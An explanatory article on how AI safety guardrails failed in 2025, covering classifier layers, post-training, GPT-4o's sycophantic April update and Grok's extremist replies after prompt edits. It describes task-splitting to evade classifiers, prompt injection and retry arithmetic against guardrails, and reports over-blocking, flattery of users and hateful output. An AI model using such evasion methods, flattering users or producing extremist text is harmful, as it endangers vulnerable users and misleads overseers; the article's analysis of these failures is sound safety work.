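# Why safety guardrails in AI products fail after updates and under attack: the incidents of 2025

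## What guardrails consist of and how updates reach users

ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot are all built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Without further training, such a model will continue a request for nerve gas instructions about as readily as a request for a bread recipe. The companies that sell these products (vendors) therefore add guardrails. A guardrail, or safeguard, is any part of an AI product meant to prevent harmful output or actions, whether inside the model or around it.

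Several guardrails failed in 2025. An update in April caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. Changed instructions led Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce extremist replies in May and July. Other failures happened late in very long conversations, or after someone deliberately tried to get around the guardrails, sometimes with little effort. Explaining any of these failures requires knowing which of the product's many parts failed.

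### One request through the layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the script of a recorded phone call that will send voters to the wrong polling place.

Many products first run a request through an input classifier, a separate model that labels messages as harmful so that the product can block them. OpenAI uses such classifiers in its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, to block requests before they reach the image model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and work on frontier AI development. The list does not include elections, so none of these classifiers would stop the phone script. When one of them flags a request, Anthropic's apps pass it to an older Claude model and tell the user. The API (the interface for other companies'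 software) by default blocks the request and gives the developer a reason.

A classifier can also miss a harmful task that is split into smaller requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 describes outside testers who tried this with hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim but allowed requests for the pieces, each permissible by itself. In four sessions, the testers got a working attack with the help of a second, weaker model. But a stricter filter can block harmless requests too. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions at launch, and the over-blocking became a running joke.

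Next, the product puts the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions, in front of the user's message, and the model processes both as one text. These instructions can have a large effect. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chat site, using identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). On single harmful requests in seven languages, the system prompt raised the share of harmless responses from 94.67% to 99.53%, cutting failures from about 53 to about 5 per thousand. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that were acceptable throughout rose from 60% (±14 points) to 94% (±7 points). With the system prompt, the model also refused 0.34% of harmless requests, compared with none without it.

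However, a developer who builds on the bare model gets none of this protection without writing an equivalent prompt. A prompt also doesn't correct every problem with a model's answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic found prompt changes less effective against answers that treated self-harm as a coping method that works.

The next guardrail is what the model itself has learned about refusing. Anthropic's testers gave Fable 5.1 a request similar to the phone script, framed as a scene for a novel in which someone makes a deceptive call about polling locations. The model helped with the scene but withheld the script, on the grounds that it would work just as well outside the story. It did worse on drugs, and in one test it declined to name a dose for an injection but then gave specific details on how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many such answers as failures, including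 some that discouraged drug use.

The model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most chat products pick with some randomness, so if the opening of a refusal has a probability of 99.9%, about one run in a thousand starts differently, even with the same weights and prompt. The serving software is not a guardrail and will not catch the phone script, but a fault in it can change which words come out and so undo what the training achieved.

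An output classifier checks the answer before the user gets it. It can catch a harmful answer even when the request, such as a question presented as fiction, may have looked innocent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block ChatGPT's replies when these go against the model's safety training. It also says that some replies got past them, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. The phone script would be hard to catch because, read alone, it is a courteous message with an address in it, and a classifier would need to know the right polling place to detect that the address is false.

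On top of all this, product rules govern who may have an account, which features they get and what happens after a violation. Anthropic admits only adults to claude.ai. OpenAI blocks more for minors and for people who have not logged in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a setting that makes the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. OpenAI also scans activity with classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with a list of known ones), and can withdraw access. Such rules may stop a person who comes back for fifty phone scripts, but usually only after the model has supplied the first. Age limits also depend on how accurately the vendor knows the user's age.

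### How a model learns to refuse

Refusals come mostly from post-training, which trains the base model further to shape how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. For a harmful request, the ideal response may be a refusal. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely.

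Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse the harmful requests used as examples, but it doesn't write in a rule that a certain subject gets a certain reply. The vendor relies on the refusals carrying over to wordings, languages and situations that were not among the examples. They usually do, but a request in an unfamiliar form may resemble the harmless examples more than the harmful ones, and then the model answers it.

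That pull comes from the same training. OpenAI's reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written principles and liked by users, and the weight given to each affects the result. Adding a signal for one purpose can therefore weaken a behaviour that another signal was reinforcing, as happened in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

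Newer training also makes it harder to classify a response as a refusal. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved towards an approach it calls safe-completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. The model may give a partial or general answer where an older one would have refused outright. This avoids many pointless refusals, but it also leaves the model to determine, sentence by sentence, how much detail is too much.

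### What vendors change after launch

The model runs on the vendor's servers, so a user's next message goes to the new version without a download and often without notice. Vendors commonly release an update to a small share of users first. OpenAI's checks before a release include an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups and compares the results.

The largest kind of update changes the model's weights. In the year after GPT-4o entered ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training and all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI still updates models without renaming them, but it now documents the updates more fully. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which both kept their names.

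System prompts are quicker to change than model weights. In April 2025, OpenAI could edit ChatGPT's system prompt in an evening, while restoring the earlier weights took about a day. Vendors also change the serving code, for instance to run a model faster or on different chips, and faults in that code degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. They also add features such as memory, web search and mailbox access, which add new text to the model's input. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made its flattery worse in some cases.

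Filters change too: Anthropic changed those in Claude Fable 5 three times between June and August 2026, and the product behaved differently after each change while keeping the same name. Anthropic released the model on June 9 and by June 11 had altered its safeguard on frontier AI development so that it sent requests to an older model. Fable 5 returned to service at the start of July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that this classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules a classifier uses to separate permitted biology requests from others, and the number of biology requests diverted to the older model fell by about 85%, Constantin reported.

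Anthropic acknowledges in its system card (a vendor's published report on a model's tests) that the results for the finished product reflect its state in early June, because prompts and classifiers change on a different schedule from models. Different product names can also mislead people into assuming different models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards.

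### The terms for measuring failure

A regression occurs when something that worked before gets worse after an update. To find one, a vendor needs a number to compare across versions, such as the violation rate, which is the share of test prompts that a model answers in a way that breaks the vendor's policy. Anthropic publishes roughly the complement, the share of responses that are harmless. The bare Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on that test, so it failed on about 5.3% of the harmful requests.

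A model's violation rate depends on the prompts used to test it, so a rate near zero may mean that the model is safe or that the test is easy. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of forbidden requests, and the company wrote that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI had by then built a harder set from multi-turn conversations that resemble real use, and it has other language models grade the answers.

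The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, written to defeat the guardrails, that get a harmful answer. It is normally higher than the violation rate. OpenAI reported that on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so 8.5% and 41% were not refused. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero, so the violation and over-refusal rates should be reported together.

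A jailbreak is a prompt the user writes to get an answer the model is meant to refuse. (Anthropic also uses the word for the software an attacker builds around the model.) In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. The victim is the user, who may have asked only for a summary of the inbox. A filter that checks only what the user typed will miss the hidden instructions.

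### Three ways to fail, and the arithmetic of repeated tries

After a vendor updates a product, the same prompt can get a worse answer than it did the week before. In a long conversation, the product stays the same, but each new answer depends on everything above it, and a model that refused at the start may comply later. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for wording that gets past the guardrail. Tests that compare old and new versions on single prompts can miss failures caused by long conversations or deliberate attacks.

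The kinds of guardrail also overlap. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, with its predecessor, Mythos Preview. The two did equally well on single messages about suicide and self-harm, with 99.67% and 99.60% harmless responses. In long conversations, the share handled acceptably fell from 70% for Mythos Preview to 54% for Mythos 5. The margins of error overlap, but Anthropic treated the drop as a regression, and its reviewers also judged the new model slightly weaker in this area. On claude.ai, with the system prompt in place, Fable 5 reached 96%. The update had weakened the model in long conversations, but the system prompt largely made up for it.

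Deliberate pressure often means trying again. Let p be the chance that a single try obtains a harmful answer. The chance that it does not is 1 - p, and if the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them come to nothing is (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one failure of the guardrail is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%. It is just under 10% for 100 attempts and 95% for 3,000. A guardrail that holds 999 times in 1,000 is therefore a weak obstacle to anyone who can run a script for a few hours, if nothing else stops them.

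Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. An average success rate of 0.1% might come from one prompt in a thousand that always works and 999 that never do. An attacker who picks one of these prompts at random and sends it a thousand times has a 0.1% chance of success, while one who tries all thousand prompts is certain to succeed.

Attackers also learn from each refusal, which raises p. The automated attacker that Anthropic built to test Fable 5 could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block and try another route, for up to 400 turns. Human participants in the company's bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find) could not rewind, and Anthropic gave this as one reason to be cautious about the participants' low success rate.

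Within one conversation, earlier attempts stay in the transcript, which can help the guardrail. Mythos 5, for example, rejected attempts to "start fresh" and continued to consider the earlier messages. Across conversations, the vendor may notice the pattern and restrict the account. The rate p also changes whenever the vendor updates the weights, the prompt or a filter, so a rate measured in June may no longer be accurate in August.

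## GPT-4o, April 2025: new reward signals made ChatGPT flatter its users

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on April 24 and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be subtle and gave little notice of it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

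Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear to the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback (a return to the previous version), which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day.

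Most of these dates come from OpenAI's May 2 report. The software developer Simon Willison, who had found the company's first statement thin, compared this longer report to a good postmortem of a service outage.

### Flattery as a safety problem

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by shaping its answers to please raters instead of making the answers better. After the April update, one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a more worrying case, reported in SiliconANGLE's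 *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), a Reddit user told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication, and the reply began, "I am so proud of you."

It is unclear how common these replies were, because users posted only individual examples and OpenAI did not give a rate in its report. According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company treats this behaviour as a safety issue because it can affect people's mental health, their emotional reliance on the chatbot and the risks they take. It acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

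Most of the guardrails in a chat product would miss harmful flattery. Someone who asks whether to quit a job tonight has not asked for anything forbidden, and a classifier for weapons or hate speech would not block an enthusiastic yes. The protection has to come from the model's training, which the update changed.

Later research suggests that even one flattering conversation can affect people. In March 2026, a Stanford team that included Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky published a study in Science with 2,405 participants. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), reports that people who had talked once with a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, against 75% in the comparison group. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again,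 which is a problem for any company that judges its model by whether users like it.

### How the reward signals combined

OpenAI builds an update to GPT-4o from many small adjustments to the training process. It tests these separately, then merges them into one model and evaluates the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment OpenAI said each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

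The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward replies that agree with them. According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the influence of a primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and the model writes two answers, one candid and one flattering. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The user-feedback signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has a share w of the total weight and the primary signal has the rest, the combined scores are

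candid: 0.8(1 - w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 - w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7w is greater than 0.3, which means feedback has more than about 43% of the weight. At 30%, the candid answer still leads by 0.71 to 0.62, but at 50% it trails by 0.65 to 0.70. Raising the weight past the threshold therefore makes training favor the flattering answer, even though both signals score the answers the same as before.

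The same numbers show why testing each change separately is not enough. Suppose two adjustments each move 25% of the weight from the primary signal to one that favours flattery in the same way. With either adjustment alone, the candid answer still scores higher, by about 0.73 to 0.60. With both, the primary signal's weight falls to 50% and the flattering answer scores higher. The real interaction must have been messier, because fresher data and memory are not reward signals, and OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

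OpenAI hedged this explanation, and its report gives neither the weights of the reward signals nor an ablation, in which engineers remove one change at a time to find which one causes the effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler version, in which OpenAI's teams reviewed the ingredients of the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The accounts agree on the role of feedback, but both depend on people inside the company. It's also unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI's first and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among the things the company ordinarily uses to teach its models. The April update may have changed how much that data counted, or the form in which training used it.

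In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might not have been enough. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried the update were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, so it would also have scored well on a measure of returning users. A short test cannot show whether those users would still have been satisfied months later.

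### What the review found

Before deciding to launch the update, OpenAI made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested them on some of its users. The version that did best with users, known internally as HH, became the April update.

The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts without real users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its written principles for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and that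 some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI lacked one.

Failing the safety evaluations could stop a release, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. They also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A model that encouraged a well-meaning user's bad idea could pass all of them.

In the A/B test, the small group of users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same kind of data it had used to train the model. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test that measures it, so the result was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

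Only the expert spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", picked up the problem, when some testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but OpenAI's report may still understate how well some of its staff understood the problem.

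OpenAI launched the update because the user data was positive, and later said this was the wrong call. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. The formal results deserved less trust than they got, because none of those tests could have detected this fault. Still, a vague feeling is a weak reason to hold back an update that has passed every formal test, and a company that always did so would release very little.

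Commercial pressure may have mattered as well. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to doubt that more use meant happier users. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (The study could not establish that heavy use was the cause.)

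### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a late-March version, called GG internally, and was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the restored model as a version from November 2024. The March version is more likely, since OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the previous version and Altman complained that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

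An early sign of trouble came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the March version was already too agreeable, comparing the April candidate with it would have shown only part of the problem, and the rollback could undo only part of it. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, and some conversations people had with it in those months, including ones about self-harm, later led to lawsuits.

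### Promises and later measurements

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It said it would give spot checks more weight and sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers to try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

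OpenAI had a sycophancy test within about three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI addressed sycophancy in post-training because a system prompt has less effect on a model's output. On the offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o.

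This is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not publish how common sycophancy had been in real traffic, so readers can't tell how much remained after the 69% fall. A model trained against a sycophancy score may also learn to avoid the flattery that the scoring detects while keeping subtler kinds. The measurement on real traffic is the better evidence because it used a random sample of replies instead of prompts chosen for the test.

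OpenAI's later publications focus more on related problems. In an October 2025 addendum, the company introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, which it had earlier described as research outside the release process. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests for deception and for emotional reliance in long simulated conversations. It also mentions that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before release. This resembles the promised alpha phase, though partners may not behave like ordinary users.

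OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's August 2026 update, has no section on sycophancy and reports no score for it, though OpenAI may well test for it before every release. The closest test in the card is again the one for emotional reliance. That problem overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can praise a terrible plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it. On this test, 96.1% of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for Plus and Pro subscribers, complied with policy, against 98.9% for the June version of its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI did not find that difference statistically significant. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus that covered OpenAI's work on flattery, still cited the figures from August 2025.

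That card also records a release decision similar to the one in April 2025. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of compliant messages fell from 96.7% for the June version to 90.1% for Sol, a statistically significant regression. OpenAI released the update anyway, noting that its online tests had found no increase in undesirable responses. Both times, OpenAI gave more weight to data from real users than to a warning. This time, however, the online tests measured bad responses directly instead of whether people liked the model, and OpenAI published the conflicting results and promised to keep investigating them.

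OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, requiring the model to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) links this requirement mainly to the model's hacking abilities, so it is only loosely a result of the flattery incident. The card also reports better results on emotional reliance than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

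Outside evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly informal. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, but gave in after repeated pushback. The university said AI companies had made substantial changes since the study. Some users still complain that ChatGPT flatters everyone, but the journalist who wrote TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* tried five ways of provoking it and got a different impression.

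### The end of GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours after paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose among personalities, including a friendly one.

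OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 but keep it available to developers through the API. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily users still chose it, but that was hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI said it had used their feedback on GPT-4o's warmth to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some were not persuaded, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they were making their own replacements.

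## Grok, May and July 2025: changed instructions produced extremist replies

OpenAI's April update changed GPT-4o's weights. When Grok posted extremist replies in May and July, xAI blamed the instructions that its software put in front of the model. Most of these replies appeared on X, the social network that xAI also owns. Users there tag @grok under a post, often to ask whether it is true, and the bot answers in public. The model's input includes the vendor's instructions and the posts in the thread, so a change to either can change the reply. (The sexualised images that Grok produced from December 2025 were a separate failure.)

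### Two edits to the system prompt

The first known case came in February 2025. X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found in its displayed reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the instruction in posts quoted by Fortune (2025). He wrote that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation and that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out. According to VentureBeat, a former xAI engineer then publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review.

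A review process was in place by May, but someone bypassed it, and an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in unrelated threads, such as those about a dog picture or a baseball player. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users objected, Grok apologized and immediately returned to the subject.

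Not all of these replies endorsed the theory. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes one that called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as imagined. That reply was still off topic, because the user had asked about a pitcher's pay.

On May 15, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change by then. xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the wording. The only version in circulation came from Grok. When users asked, it produced an instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and bring it up "even if the query is unrelated". AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reprints this text but warns that the model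 may have made it up.

The alleged instruction is also consistent with a reply from May 15, in which Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust and wrote that it was sceptical of the figure "without primary evidence". The instruction also included requests for more "primary data" and for scepticism towards mainstream narratives. The Decoder suggested that Grok had applied this scepticism to a subject nobody had intended, but xAI did not confirm a link.

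xAI made three promises, which VentureBeat printed in full. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a 24-hour monitoring team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

### Sixteen hours in July

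On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the holiday weekend, the company edited Grok's prompt, which it now published. In the new version, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On the morning of July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were already complaining about the result.

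A second change was already live by that morning. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI had updated some code that runs before the model does. The update brought back old instructions that engineers had marked for removal. It stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. the next day.

The worst replies came after a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It told another user that Hitler would round people up and use camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a 1992 video game.

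xAI apologised at length on the night of July 11. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints the explanation, including how xAI looked for the cause. Its engineers had run ablations on the instructions, taking out lines to see whether the bad replies went away.

xAI blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) also copied out. One began "You tell it like it is" and added that Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the response. The last read "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and told Grok not to repeat what the post had already said.

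xAI did not publish how many posts it had tried, or how often hateful replies appeared with and without each line. Those numbers would matter because lines can interact. Suppose that hateful replies appear only when two lines are both present. Removing either one then cures the fault, so each looks like the whole cause. If either line is enough by itself, removing just one changes nothing, and both look harmless. Engineers have to test combinations to tell these cases apart.

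### How an order about tone can override a refusal

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and two would suit any chatty social media bot. An instruction to match the tone doesn't conflict with what the model has learned about hate speech in most threads, but it does in a hateful thread, because the reply that best matches the tone is hateful. Refusal is a learned tendency that other text in the input can outweigh. xAI concluded that the instruction led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts ahead of "responding responsibly or refusing to respond".

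The instruction to copy a user's tone also came from the vendor. Developers commonly train models to give the vendor's instructions more weight than the user's, partly so that a user can't talk the model out of its limits. A troll who asks a bot to copy his tone has only a user's authority, but here xAI's instructions already called for it and so reinforced his request. The line about being human and engaging probably made this worse, since refusing would have seemed to conflict with it.

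Grok's replies then became part of the thread. According to xAI, the changed instructions reinforced any leaning users had already triggered in the thread, including hate speech. If the first reply went slightly too far, the next had a more extreme tone to imitate. A user could therefore get an answer about camps in several small steps without asking for it outright.

### Testing xAI's account

xAI's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", and some evidence supports this. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *No, Grok, No* said at the time that, by all reports, the public bot had gone wrong but the private Grok tab had not. If both ran the same model, the cause must have been in the instructions or code that only the bot used. Futurism cites a report in The Information in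 which someone who had worked closely with Grok models thought the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies. The person also said the version on X seemed to lack basic controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training.

The edits of the holiday weekend complicate this. xAI did not list the public line about politically incorrect claims among the causes, although it closely resembles the first line that the company blamed. xAI deleted the public line after the Hitler posts but soon restored it in the revised prompts that The Decoder quotes, with an added demand for empirical evidence "rather than anecdotal claims", so the company apparently did not consider it dangerous. Mowshowitz also quotes an observer who noticed that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. Without those warnings, a hateful thread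 could have influenced Grok more even before the old instructions came back.

Grok's replies had become worse before it praised Hitler. In an exchange that Mowshowitz places earlier, a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives. The question was leading, but a working guardrail should have handled it. If the exchange happened before the night of July 7, the upstream update can't have caused it.

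Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified", according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated the bot. Engadget reported that some of the antisemitic replies came without any prompting. The words Czopek quotes from the troll account are cruel but not antisemitic, so matching their tone would not have led Grok to Jewish surnames. The instruction to be engaging may explain why Grok gave a shocking opinion, but not why that opinion was antisemitic. The antisemitism must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's training data or other posts on X. However, Mowshowitz warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks unprompted in a screenshot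 may have been prompted.

Musk himself weakened the official account. He had blamed "a system prompt regression", PC Gamer reported, but on July 12 he wrote, in a post reproduced by Maginative, that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both statements can be true if xAI meant only that the weights did not change on July 7. A model that has absorbed extremist text and learned only weak refusals may still behave well until an instruction triggers extremist replies. Removing instructions to test their effect can't reveal such a weakness, because every test uses the same model.

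Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a likelier cause than a system prompt. He told Engadget (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*) that he would prevent hateful output in post-training, or at least run a model that detects hate speech. He said relying on one prompt would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Messing had no inside knowledge, and he was discussing the deleted public line, not the three that xAI later named. But whatever the trigger was, a good hate speech detector would have blocked most of these posts. xAI said after the incident that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that Grok had no effective output classifier for hate speech before then.

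The old instructions probably triggered the worst replies. But the weekend's edits had already made such replies more likely, and Grok's own refusals were too weak to prevent them.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the prompts in xAI's public GitHub repository and compare versions, which is how people noticed the line about politically incorrect claims, but they can't tell whether the bot is running that text. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reports that the "tell it like it is" line appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. This doesn't contradict xAI's account, since old code could have inserted the line. But someone who checked the repository on July 8 would not have found the instructions that xAI later blamed. xAI copied its prompts there by hand, and Willison urged the company to make the repository update automatically with every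 deployment.

Outsiders can also rerun old prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the Times ran xAI's past system prompts through the API and compared the answers to 41 political questions. It concluded that xAI had pushed the public Grok to the right, sometimes after Musk complained about an answer. A business version without those instructions gave more neutral answers. This is good evidence that a prompt can shift a model's politics without a change to its weights. Repeating the July failure would be harder, because a tester would need the full set of deprecated instructions, the original threads and the model as it was that day.

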